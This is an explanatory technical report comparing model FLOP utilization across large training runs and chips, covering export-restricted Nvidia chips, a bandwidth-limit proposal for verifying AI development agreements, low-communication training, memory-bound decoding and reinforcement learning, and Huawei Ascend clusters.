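Without a controlled test, one might compare the MFU of developers who had restricted chips with the MFU of those who did not. Three other large runs are useful for comparison with DeepSeek-V3: Meta's Llama 3 and a run with ByteDance's MegaScale training system, both from 2024, and Reflection AI's Beam, which the company trained on GB300s, the newest chips in this comparison. The MegaScale paper reports an MFU of 55.2% for a model of 175 billion weights on 12,288 chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes both the A100 and the A800.

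| Model or system | Chip | Number of chips | Model type | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | MFU | Achieved TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 2,048 | Mixture of experts | 989 | 38.9% | 385 |
| Llama 3 | H100 | about 16,000 | Dense | 989 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| MegaScale | Ampere | 12,288 | Dense | 312 | 55.2% | 172 |
| Beam, steady running | GB300 | 6,144 | Mixture of experts | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |
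| Beam, all executed steps | GB300 | 6,144 | Mixture of experts | 2,250 | 18% | 405 |

The achieved rates are MFU times peak, except for DeepSeek's, which it reports directly.

Chip-to-chip bandwidth alone does not determine MFU, since Beam's MFU was about half of DeepSeek-V3's despite its faster links. NVLink on Beam's GB300s carries 900 GB/s in each direction, about twice as much per unit of arithmetic as on DeepSeek's H800s. Reflection also kept all expert traffic on NVLink during pre-training, within groups of 64 chips in a 72-chip rack, whereas most of DeepSeek's had to cross InfiniBand.

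Beam's chips still averaged 23% more throughput than DeepSeek's H800s in steady running, at 473 TFLOP/s each, but their peak is 2.3 times the H800's.

#### Why the figures can't isolate bandwidth

The four developers measured different things. Adjusted for its use of FP8, DeepSeek's MFU is about 22%, close to Beam's 21%. Reflection trained Beam mainly in BF16.

The peak can also be ambiguous, because manufacturers usually advertise the faster rate for sparse matrices. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that sparsity roughly doubles the BF16 figures and that this often causes confusion. The A100's BF16 peak is 312 TFLOP/s without sparsity and 624 with it, and TechPowerUp used the larger number in its A800 estimate. Dividing by 624 instead of 312 would halve the reported MFU for the same run.

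Software affects training throughput more than lower chip-to-chip bandwidth does. ByteDance reports that MegaScale trained 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, so the older software would have reached about 41% of peak throughput on the same chips and model. At Reflection, a routine that normalizes intermediate results occupied so many of the chip's processor cores that the communication routines could not run alongside it. Replacing the routine with another library's version cut the time per step by 10%.

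MFU also depends on the workload. After pre-training, Reflection continued training Beam on longer texts, and the median MFU fell to 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with sequences of 512,000. Part of this drop may come from Reflection's MFU formula, which omits the arithmetic for attention even though it grows as texts get longer.

Even between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose MFUs look alike, the models put very different loads on the links. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 needs 2,448 GFLOP per token, almost ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3. It is also more than twice as wide, so by the earlier formula for tensor parallelism it would lose less to slow links:

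| Model | Width | Extra time on the H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (405 billion weights) | 16,384 | 14% |
| GPT-3-sized model | 12,288 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3, if it had used tensor parallelism | 7,168 | 28% |

These figures assume groups of eight chips that run at 60% of peak while computing, with no overlap between computation and communication. On those assumptions, Meta might have needed about a seventh more time on H800s if it had changed nothing else. DeepSeek avoided its larger penalty by dropping tensor parallelism, but MFU doesn't measure the effort this took.

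A high MFU can still rule out a large loss. Chips that average 55% of their peak spend at most 45% of their time waiting. If ByteDance's Ampere chips were A100s, moving the run to A800s would have made it at most 22% longer, as long as transfers that overlapped with computation still caused no waiting. That is well below the 43% implied by the MyDrivers figure. The same reasoning gives only a very loose limit for the H800, because Llama 3's MFU of about 41% would allow a run to take up to 74% longer.

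### Cutting the links between groups of chips

The A800 and H800 lost between a third and a little over half of their NVLink bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines a much larger cut for a different purpose. Suppose two countries agree not to carry out large training runs but want to keep running existing models on their AI chips. Each then needs a way to check that the other's data centers are not secretly training.

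The proposal would divide the chips into pods of about 128. Chips within a pod would keep their fast links, but special network equipment would limit traffic between pods to about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) in each direction, compared with 400,000 Mb/s for the network adapter of a single H800 or H100. Inspectors and security cameras could confirm that the equipment was in place without seeing any code, data or model weights.

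This is nearly the reverse of the H800, in which Nvidia slowed the links within a server but not the links between servers. The H800's design slows training somewhat at any scale. A limit between pods has little effect on a single pod but is meant to keep many pods from working together.

#### How they arrive at 1 Mb/s

The method depends on a large difference between the amount of data that pods exchange in training and the amount needed to run a finished model. Scher and Thiergart use the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 as their example because Meta trained it with each copy of the model spread across 128 H100s.

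With ordinary data parallelism at two bytes per weight, each pod exchanges about 810 GB of gradients in each direction per step. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs roughly 131 GB/s of bandwidth each way.

A pod that only answers users' questions sends and receives text. In tests, Meta processed about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which scales to 40,000 per second for a pod. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 128,000 and fits in 17 bits, so the pod needs about 85 KB/s. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as running the model.

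Not every limit in that range would work, because a developer trying to cheat would use methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a developer could compress its gradients 100-fold and exchange them once every 100 steps, which reduces the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. They then divide by 100, to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, and get roughly 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s.

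| Traffic in and out of a pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 131 GB/s |
| Compressed 100-fold, once every 100 steps | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Running the model for users | 85 KB/s |

At 125 KB/s, an ordinary exchange of gradients would take about 75 days per training step. A compressed exchange would take 18 hours for every 100 steps, while the computing for those steps takes only about ten minutes.

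Smaller bandwidth cuts would have much less effect. The 131 GB/s that a pod needs for ordinary data parallelism is only about 1 GB/s per chip, a fiftieth of what one InfiniBand adapter can carry. Developers could therefore compensate for a large cut to this network's bandwidth by sending data while the chips compute, so only an extreme limit would prevent training.

#### The largest slowdown a limit can cause

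A developer can always train on a single pod and ignore the others, however strict the limit is. Llama 3's cluster of about 16,000 H100s contains 128 pods, so the limit could make the same run at most 128 times as long. Scher and Thiergart's target of a 100-fold slowdown is close to that maximum. A 2,048-chip cluster like DeepSeek's contains only 16 pods, so the limit could slow training by at most a factor of 16.

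A single pod is still slow for large runs. At the 385 TFLOP/s per chip that DeepSeek achieved, 128 chips would need nearly two and a half years to match the effective compute of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. An agreement that aimed to prevent smaller runs would need smaller pods, which would make running large models less efficient.

#### Ways around it

Pipeline parallelism needs less communication than data parallelism because pods pass on the results for each token instead of a gradient for every weight. Scher and Thiergart consider a developer who claims to be running models on 128 pods but is secretly training one enormous model with each pod as a pipeline stage. If the model represents each token with 5,000 numbers, a bandwidth of 125 KB/s allows 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data 100-fold raises this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama 3's training.

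The pods also need an occasional fast connection, since loading Llama 3's weights at 125 KB/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that briefly allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating developer could use these periods to combine the pods' work, but each pod would have trained alone for about 28,000 steps since the last one.

Hidden radio links would be a more direct way to cheat. A 5G phone reaches about 500 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment that trained models with 1 billion weights over links of that speed, and they suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

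The proposal has other weaknesses. Models that produce images or video need more output bandwidth than 1 Mb/s allows. A country that leaves the agreement can easily remove the limit. A larger problem could arise if companies began using most of the compute behind a new model to generate synthetic training data with an existing one. Pods could then do most of the work without fast links between them.

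### Training that synchronizes rarely

The assumption that developers could exchange gradients every 100 steps comes from research on low-communication training. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind developed. It is a form of data parallelism in which the copies of the model train separately for long periods:

1. Every pod starts with the same weights.
2. Each pod trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, often between 100 and 500, without contacting the others.
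3. Each pod calculates how far its weights have moved and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences, treats the average like a gradient and updates the shared weights.
5. Every pod receives the new weights and starts again.

Each exchange sends about as much data as in ordinary data parallelism, but exchanging only every 500 steps divides the average bandwidth needed by 500. For Llama 3, that would be about 260 MB/s per pod instead of 131 GB/s. Compressing the differences reduces the bandwidth further. Scher and Thiergart point to CocktailSGD, which compressed gradients 117-fold without hurting results, although its developers tested it on fine-tuning, not pre-training.

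Waiting so long lets the copies drift apart, because each pod adjusts its weights to its own text. Averaging weights that have moved in different directions gives a less useful update than combining gradients at every step. The drift generally grows with the number of steps between exchanges.

#### How large the penalty is

The early results were encouraging but came from small models. With 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo matched ordinary data parallelism on a model of 150 million weights. The company Prime Intellect repeated the method with 1.1 billion weights in its OpenDiLoCo project. With 125 steps between exchanges, the model did slightly worse than an ordinary run with the same total FLOP, and with 500 steps the gap was larger. Another group trained a model of 7 billion weights with a similar method, but Scher and Thiergart note that the group doesn't appear to have adjusted for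 total FLOP, so its result can't be used to measure the penalty from less frequent exchanges.

Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on computers on three continents and released it in November 2024. The run processed about a trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or a sixtieth of the effective compute of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

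A later paper, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025), casts doubt on the idea that the penalty grows with model size. It tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion weights and found that, when well tuned, DiLoCo compared better with data parallelism as models grew, and sometimes reached a lower loss with the same number of tokens. Part of OpenDiLoCo's penalty may therefore have come from its settings. However, the largest model tested is about a fortieth the size of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3, and the trend may not continue that far.

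Under the proposed 1 Mb/s limit, a pod training Llama 3 would need about 10,500 steps between exchanges to avoid waiting for the network, even with 100-fold compression. That is 21 times as many as in the original DiLoCo experiment. Better compression could reduce that number, and Scher and Thiergart expect any limit would need to change as the methods improve.

#### A loss that MFU doesn't register

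Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo can keep MFU high because chips compute instead of waiting for the network, but each operation may contribute less to the model. If a run needs 10% more tokens to reach the same quality, its developer would report 10% more effective compute, even though the extra work only makes up for the slow network.

These methods would not have helped much with the H800. They reduce the traffic between copies of a model, which Nvidia's changes did not slow, but not the tensor-parallel and expert traffic within a copy. They are more useful to a developer whose chips are spread across several data centers, because each site can train its own copy on fast local links and exchange weights over an ordinary long-distance connection.

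## What changes when arithmetic or memory bandwidth is limited instead?

The H20 is the reverse of the H800, with fast links and memory but only about one-seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed. It does roughly a sixth of an H100's work in pre-training, but can be slightly faster than an H100 at generating text. Developers now generate a great deal of text during training, so the H20's effective compute depends heavily on the kind of training.

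### The roofline model

For any calculation, a chip has to read numbers from memory and then do arithmetic on them, and the slower of the two sets the pace. The roofline model, which Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, credits to Williams, Waterman and Patterson, expresses this in one formula:

attainable FLOP/s = the lower of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

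FLOP per byte is the amount of arithmetic the calculation does for each byte it reads. On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line as FLOP per byte increases, then goes flat at the chip's peak, which gives the model its name. The line meets the flat part at the chip's machine balance, which is its peak arithmetic divided by its memory bandwidth. In BF16:

H100: 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

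H200: 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 4.8 TB/s ≈ 206 FLOP per byte

H20: 148 TFLOP/s ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 37 FLOP per byte

A calculation that does fewer FLOP per byte than the chip's balance leaves arithmetic units idle while they wait for memory, and one that does more leaves memory bandwidth unused. The H800 has the same balance as the H100 because Nvidia cut neither its arithmetic speed nor its memory bandwidth. Balance can differ between versions of one chip, though, and *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates 214 FLOP per byte for the H100 NVL, which has faster memory and slower arithmetic than the server version. The H20's 37 is closer to an ordinary CPU's balance than to the H100's. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates 20 for a CPU with 1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic and 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

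### Why pre-training depends on arithmetic

Most of the arithmetic in pre-training is the multiplication of a matrix of weights by a batch of tokens. Suppose the matrix has h × h weights and the chip multiplies it by t tokens of h numbers each. That takes 2h²t FLOP. In BF16 the chip reads 2h² bytes of weights and 2ht bytes of tokens, so:

FLOP per byte = ht ÷ (h + t)

For the GPT-3-sized model from the earlier examples, with a width of 12,288 and a sequence of 2,048 tokens, this gives about 1,755 FLOP per byte, far above the balance of any of these chips. Real figures are lower because the 302 MB weight matrix doesn't fit in the H100's 60 MB on-chip cache, so the chip works through the matrix in blocks and reads some numbers more than once. But even if it read five times as many bytes, it would still do about 350 FLOP per byte. Some pre-training steps, such as updating the weights, do little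 arithmetic per byte, but they take up a small part of the time.

Arithmetic limits the H20's speed in pre-training, and its extra memory bandwidth hardly helps. In the earlier example of one layer on eight chips, each computing at 60% of its peak, the H20 needs 31.3 milliseconds for arithmetic and 0.8 for communication. Its MFU is 58%, compared with 51% for the H100 and 44% for the H800. But it achieves only 87 TFLOP/s, compared with 509 for the H100 and 431 for the H800. The H100 is 5.9 times as fast as the H20 here, slightly less than the 6.7-fold difference in their peak speeds.

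The H20's links are also far faster than its arithmetic needs. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a balance for links similar to the one for memory. Each time an expert processes a token, the chip does 6hd FLOP and exchanges 3h bytes with other chips, where d is the expert's inner width. That makes 2d FLOP per byte, or 6,144 for the larger V4 model, so each GB/s of link bandwidth can support about 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. The H20's FP8 peak is about 296 TFLOP/s, which needs only 48 GB/s, roughly what one InfiniBand adapter provides. The H800's NVLink, at 200 GB/s in each direction, can support about 1,230 of the chip's 1,979 TFLOP/s.

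### Why generating text depends on memory

During decoding, a language model generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In the earlier phase, prefill, it can process all the tokens of the user's prompt together, as in the forward pass of pre-training. In decoding, t is 1, so the formula gives about 1 FLOP per byte in BF16, or 2 if each weight takes up one byte. At 1 FLOP per byte, an H100 can reach at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of 1% of its peak. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decoding with Alibaba's Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill.

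This gives a simple upper bound on speed. A model with 70 billion weights in 8 bits takes up 70 GB, and the chip has to read all of it for each token:

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H20 is 19% faster than the H100 because its memory bandwidth is 19% higher. Each token needs about 140 GFLOP, so 57 tokens per second use 8 TFLOP/s, less than 3% of the H20's FP8 peak. The 19% advantage is close to what analysts claimed. Before Nvidia had started mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that a chip for China would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. *Ban the H20*, an article in the China policy newsletter ChinaTalk, says the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at its peak and has 25% less delay between tokens when it serves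 few users.

Real chips can fall far short of the bound. Chen timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, generating one reply at a time. The L4, a cheap chip with 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, reached about 80% of the speed its memory allows on one of the models, but the H100 reached only 27%. Chen suspected that the gap came from the time the host computer takes to launch each small piece of work, which matters more when the chip finishes sooner. He tested this by recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it as a block. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times, which explains part of the H100's gap but leaves most of it. A 70-billion-weight model would probably come closer to its bound, because the chip must read several times as much data for each token.

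#### Many users at once

Developers rarely serve one user at a time. If a chip generates the next token for 32 conversations together, it reads the weights once and uses them 32 times. Adding conversations raises the FLOP per byte until arithmetic becomes the limit, which happens with far fewer conversations on the H20. The table gives upper bounds for the same model, in tokens per second across all conversations, and leaves out the memory traffic specific to each conversation.

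| Conversations at once | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 |
| 256 | 12,250 | 2,110 |

If the attention cache is ignored, the H20 falls behind the H100 at about 45 conversations. The cache is a separate record of each conversation that the chip must read for every new token, and conversations cannot share it. For a model with the cache of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it takes up about 2.6 GB in a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by 2.6 GB gives a maximum of about 1,280 tokens per second for each H100 and 1,530 for each H20, which batching cannot raise. With long conversations and a large cache, the H20 therefore stays ahead however many users the developer serves.

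Two studies of the H20 suggest that memory isn't always its limit. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) presents ForeSight, software that predicts a chip's speed from a recorded run, and uses it to redesign the H20 for an 8-billion-weight model serving 64 requests. Removing two of the H20's six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which provide a third of its bandwidth, lowers the predicted throughput by less than 2%. By the roofline, memory should limit decoding in this test, since reading up to 50 GB per step takes 12.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes only about 7 at peak. The prediction implies that the H20's processor cores run well below their peak on this work. However, the result is only a prediction, and it covers one small model.

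The second study, *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, uses speeds profiled on real chips to model a service with prompts averaging 27,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. In a fleet of 96 H20s, the best arrangement has 72 chips reading prompts and 24 generating replies. Replacing 32 of the H20s with H200s, which read the longer prompts, raises throughput by 54%, or about 15% for the same money. The published throughputs imply that a group of eight H200s reads prompts about 2.6 times as fast as a group of eight H20s, although its peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high.

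### Shrinking the attention cache

The attention cache stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. In most models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values to save space. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, or 516 KB per token in BF16.

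DeepSeek compresses the cache further with multi-head latent attention. The model stores one short vector per token in each layer, and each head computes its keys and values from that vector. The model learns this compression during training. Zhao and colleagues report a cache of 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, or 576 numbers in each of 61 layers. The table shows the cache size for a 100,000-token conversation and the time an H20 would take to read all of it once.

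| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Time to read it on an H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51.6 GB | 12.9 ms |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 32.8 GB | 8.2 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB | 1.8 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | 0.02 ms |

The last row comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and leaves out a small extra cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the conversation. The earlier V4 models shrink the cache by merging the entries of neighboring tokens. According to a guide to *DeepSeek-V4* on Hugging Face, about half of the layers merge every four tokens into one entry and search for the most relevant entries, while the others merge every 128 tokens and use all of the entries. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Its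 cache is about 2% of the size of a conventional design's. V4.1-Flash also shares cache entries between layers and stores them in 4 bits.

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024, before the United States limited memory bandwidth, so it can't have been a response to those limits. But it makes them less effective, because a model with a small cache needs less bandwidth to generate text. It also makes the H100 the better chip instead of the H20. If the 70-billion-weight model above had DeepSeek-V3's cache, the memory ceiling for conversations of 8,000 tokens would rise to about 5,960 tokens per second on an H100. The H20's arithmetic would still limit that chip to about 2,110.

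### Reinforcement learning

Memory bandwidth matters for training because of reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to teach models to reason and to carry out long tasks. The model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the rollouts is decoding, and it takes up most of the time:

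- *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for rollouts, 7% for scoring and 22% for training, on a task in which another model judged the answers.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when responses could reach 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.
- *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) finds at least 50% even for a model of 1.5 billion weights on four GPUs.

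*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements that put rollouts' share of training time at about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and notes that the share is lower when responses are short. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the slow rollouts mainly to memory bandwidth, but GPUs also spend some of the time waiting for each other. In one training step described in *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase while others completed longer responses. Faster memory shortens that wait too, because a chip finishing its last few responses has little to batch together, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

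These are shares of time, and the shares of FLOP are very different. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight and training on it takes about six, so if the developer trains once on every token, rollouts account for a quarter of the arithmetic. If rollouts also take 90% of the time, the chips do arithmetic about 27 times as fast in the training phase as during rollouts.

The H20 can therefore be a poor chip for pre-training but a good one for reinforcement learning. If a developer moves a reinforcement learning run from H100s to the same number of H20s, the rollouts speed up by the ratio of the memory bandwidths, but the training phase takes 5.9 times as long, as in the layer example. The table shows the H20's throughput as a percentage of the H100's.

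| Share of the H100's time spent on rollouts | H20's throughput relative to the H100 |
|---|---|
| 0% (pre-training) | 17% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 92% |

In the 90% case, the H100's MFU over the whole run would be about 7% and the H20's about 34%. An H20 has 15% of an H100's nominal compute in every row, which is nearly the right ratio for pre-training but too low by a factor of five for this kind of reinforcement learning. The table shows the H20's best case because it assumes that arithmetic never limits rollouts. Arithmetic would limit large batches of short responses, especially with a compressed cache. An H800 would lose only about 2% in the 90% case if the rollouts don't have to wait for its links.

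A developer with both kinds of chip could do better still by generating rollouts on H20s and training on H800s. How much these gains matter for a complete model depends on the share of the total budget that goes to reinforcement learning, which these measurements don't cover.

### The dispute over controlling memory bandwidth

The case for limiting memory bandwidth rests on a change in how developers use generated text. In *The H20 Problem* (April 2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the export rules date from a time when running models played little part in developing them. Developers now use generated text for reinforcement learning and as synthetic training data, and reasoning models give better answers when they generate more text before replying. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s when the report came out. IFP proposed that BIS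 cover such chips either by restricting every data-center chip packaged with memory that is already controlled when sold separately, or by adding memory bandwidth to its parameters, which would let it adjust the threshold over time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the same argument in a letter to the Trump administration. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, made a different one after the government allowed sales again in the summer of 2025. He wrote that the H20 was far ahead of anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in its memory, and asked for new rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

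Supporters of exports argue that if Nvidia can't sell to China, Huawei will fill the gap and grow stronger. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) rejects this argument in the case of the B30A, a later and much faster chip than the H20. It estimates that China will produce only enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and it expects Beijing to steer buyers to Huawei whatever the United States sells. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht objects that critics of the exports say Nvidia's influence led to the decision to allow sales, and overlook a strategic argument for exporting the capacity to run models.

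The rollout figures support IFP's premise that generation has become a large part of training. But a limit on memory bandwidth slows generation for ordinary users as well as for training, so one's view of the limit depends partly on whether one wants Chinese companies to serve their customers with American chips. Software also weakens the limit over time, for example by shrinking the attention cache.

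Buyers had time to stockpile before the December 2024 limit on memory sold separately took effect. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies acquired 7 million Samsung memory chips, probably worth over $1 billion, in the month before it did.

BIS adopted memory bandwidth as a parameter in January 2026, but its limit of 6,500 GB/s is 63% higher than the H20's bandwidth. A chip just under that limit could generate up to 93 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight model, compared with 57 for the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling nine months earlier.

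## How much of their nominal compute do Huawei's Ascend clusters deliver?

Developers in China can avoid the American limits by buying Huawei's Ascend chips, the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. Huawei and its partners report an MFU of 30% to 41% for large mixture-of-experts models on tuned Ascend clusters, close to what DeepSeek reached on H800s. MFU depends heavily on software, and one 2026 project that started below 12% nearly tripled its MFU without changing the chips.

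### Slower chips in larger pods

Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processor dies in one package. Huawei's engineers put its BF16 peak at 752 TFLOP/s, about three quarters of an H100's, although the company also advertises 800. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that the 910C reached roughly 60% of the H100's inference performance in earlier DeepSeek tests.

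Huawei makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 pod holds 384 of these chips across 48 servers. The Unified Bus network links every chip in the pod to every other and is nearly as fast between servers as within one, so traffic between the pod's servers does not need InfiniBand.

| Chip | Peak BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Scale-up links, both directions (GB/s) | Chips on those links |
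|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 900 | 8 |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | 400 | 8 |
| GB300 | 2,250 | about 8,000 | 1,800 | 72 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 3,200 | 784 | 384 |

The 910C has slightly more link bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the H100, and about 2.6 times as much as the H800. A full CloudMatrix pod has a BF16 peak of about 289,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 162,000 for a rack of 72 GB300s. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the pod draws almost four times as much power as Nvidia's previous-generation 72-chip rack, the GB200.

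The BF16 column understates the 910C's disadvantage in FP8 training, because the chip has no FP8 arithmetic. An H800 has 1.3 times the peak of a 910C in BF16, but 2.6 times for a developer who trains mostly in FP8, as DeepSeek did.

Huawei plans to add FP8 support with its next generation of chips, the Ascend 950, announced in September 2025. The planned chip has a peak of about 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8, half that of an H100, and links of 2,000 GB/s. Huawei plans to release the training version, with 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, at the end of 2026 in pods of up to 8,192 chips. It is therefore still relying more on fast links and large pods than on fast chips.

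### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C

The most detailed public account of training on the 910C is *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute that describes how the team post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CloudMatrix pods. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which each token uses 49 billion, according to DeepSeek's report *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026).

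The team trained the model further on texts about operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), then fine-tuned it on worked examples. The team updated every weight, which takes the same forward and backward passes as pre-training. It used no reinforcement learning, so the chips did not spend most of their time generating text.

The team lists 64 GB of memory for each "NPU" (Huawei's term for its AI processors), but a complete 910C has 128 GB, so the team's NPU is almost certainly one die, or half a chip. Multiplying the team's NPU counts by the peak performance of a whole 910C would overstate nominal compute by a factor of two.

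#### Where the time went

The team began with an open-source recipe for training the model on Ascend, which reached an MFU of 11.67%. It then recorded every operation the chips ran. Communication accounted for 52.2% of the total time of these operations:

| Kind of parallelism | Time (seconds) | Share of communication | Share of all operation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data | 19.71 | 48.4% | 25.2% |
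| Pipeline | 14.95 | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Expert | 5.91 | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Expert traffic was the main communication problem on DeepSeek's H800s, but it took less than 8% of operation time on the CloudMatrix pods, which the team credits to the fast links. Tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek had avoided altogether, was part of the category that took the most time.

Faster links would not have removed all of the 52%. The team attributes much of the pipeline time to chips waiting for data from an earlier stage, because the stages had unequal amounts of work. A faster network would not have made the earlier stage finish computing sooner.

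Communication was only part of the problem. If it never overlapped with computation, the chips spent about 48% of the time computing, and an MFU of 11.67% means they averaged only about 24% of peak during that time. Even a perfect network would therefore have roughly doubled MFU at most.

#### Idle matrix units

A 910C has separate units for matrix multiplication and for simpler vector operations. The matrix units provide nearly all of the chip's peak FLOP/s, but matrix multiplications took only a third of the computing time, or about 16% of all operation time. This largely explains the MFU of 11.67%.

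Much of the rest went to DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. This reduces the arithmetic, but the chip has to find the selected entries, collect them from scattered places in memory and, in the backward pass, write results back to the same places. The backward pass of one such operation took 16.9% of the computing time, more than any other operation, and the chip's arithmetic units were busy for about a tenth of that time. Sparse attention as a whole took roughly a quarter of the computing time, more than the dense and expert matrix multiplications that the team compares it with.

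In the roofline model, memory traffic limits these operations because they do little arithmetic per byte. But the team also blames control logic, the work of calculating addresses and deciding what to fetch next, which more memory bandwidth would not speed up.

The remaining time was spread over the 206,503 mostly tiny operations that one training step launched, not counting communication. The most frequent, which converts numbers from one format to another, ran 40,063 times and took 6% of the computing time. Every launch adds a fixed overhead, and the chip often wrote a result to memory only to read it back for the next operation.

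### How software raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22%

The *SLAI T-Rex* team divided the work differently, moved some data to the servers' CPUs, and rewrote the slowest operations.

#### Dividing the work

The team split attention over two dies and did not split the experts, although the simplest way to fit the model on dies with only 64 GB of memory each is to split every layer over four. In the earlier formula for tensor parallelism, the ratio of waiting to arithmetic is proportional to the group size minus one, so going from four dies to two cuts it by two thirds. Each die also multiplies larger matrices, which is more efficient.

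To shorten the pipeline bubble, the team gave each die several short blocks of layers, a method that Narayanan and colleagues had described for A100s. The team rejected DualPipeV, a schedule that Qi and colleagues suggested and DeepSeek adopted, partly because it expected DualPipeV to double the weights on each die. That objection is doubtful, because Qi and colleagues designed the schedule to avoid this duplication. The team's other reason is stronger. DualPipeV mainly helps by hiding delays from expert traffic, and those delays were small on these pods.

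The team also made use of the waiting time in each expert layer. A die can't start sending tokens to experts until it has the token count for each one, but while it waits it can run the shared expert, which doesn't depend on those counts.

#### Moving data off the chip

The team kept the high-precision weights and the optimizer's running averages in the server's CPU memory and loaded them onto each die in pieces. While a die updates one piece, it fetches the next and returns the previous one, so most of the transfer time overlaps with the update. This frees memory on the die for larger microbatches and for more of the intermediate results it would otherwise have to recalculate.

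#### Rewriting the operations

For the sparse-attention operations, the team built AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites low-level code. A mathematical solver first generates a plan for splitting the work among the chip's cores and memories. The agent then edits the code, runs it on real chips and keeps a version only if it passes an accuracy test and is at least 2% faster.

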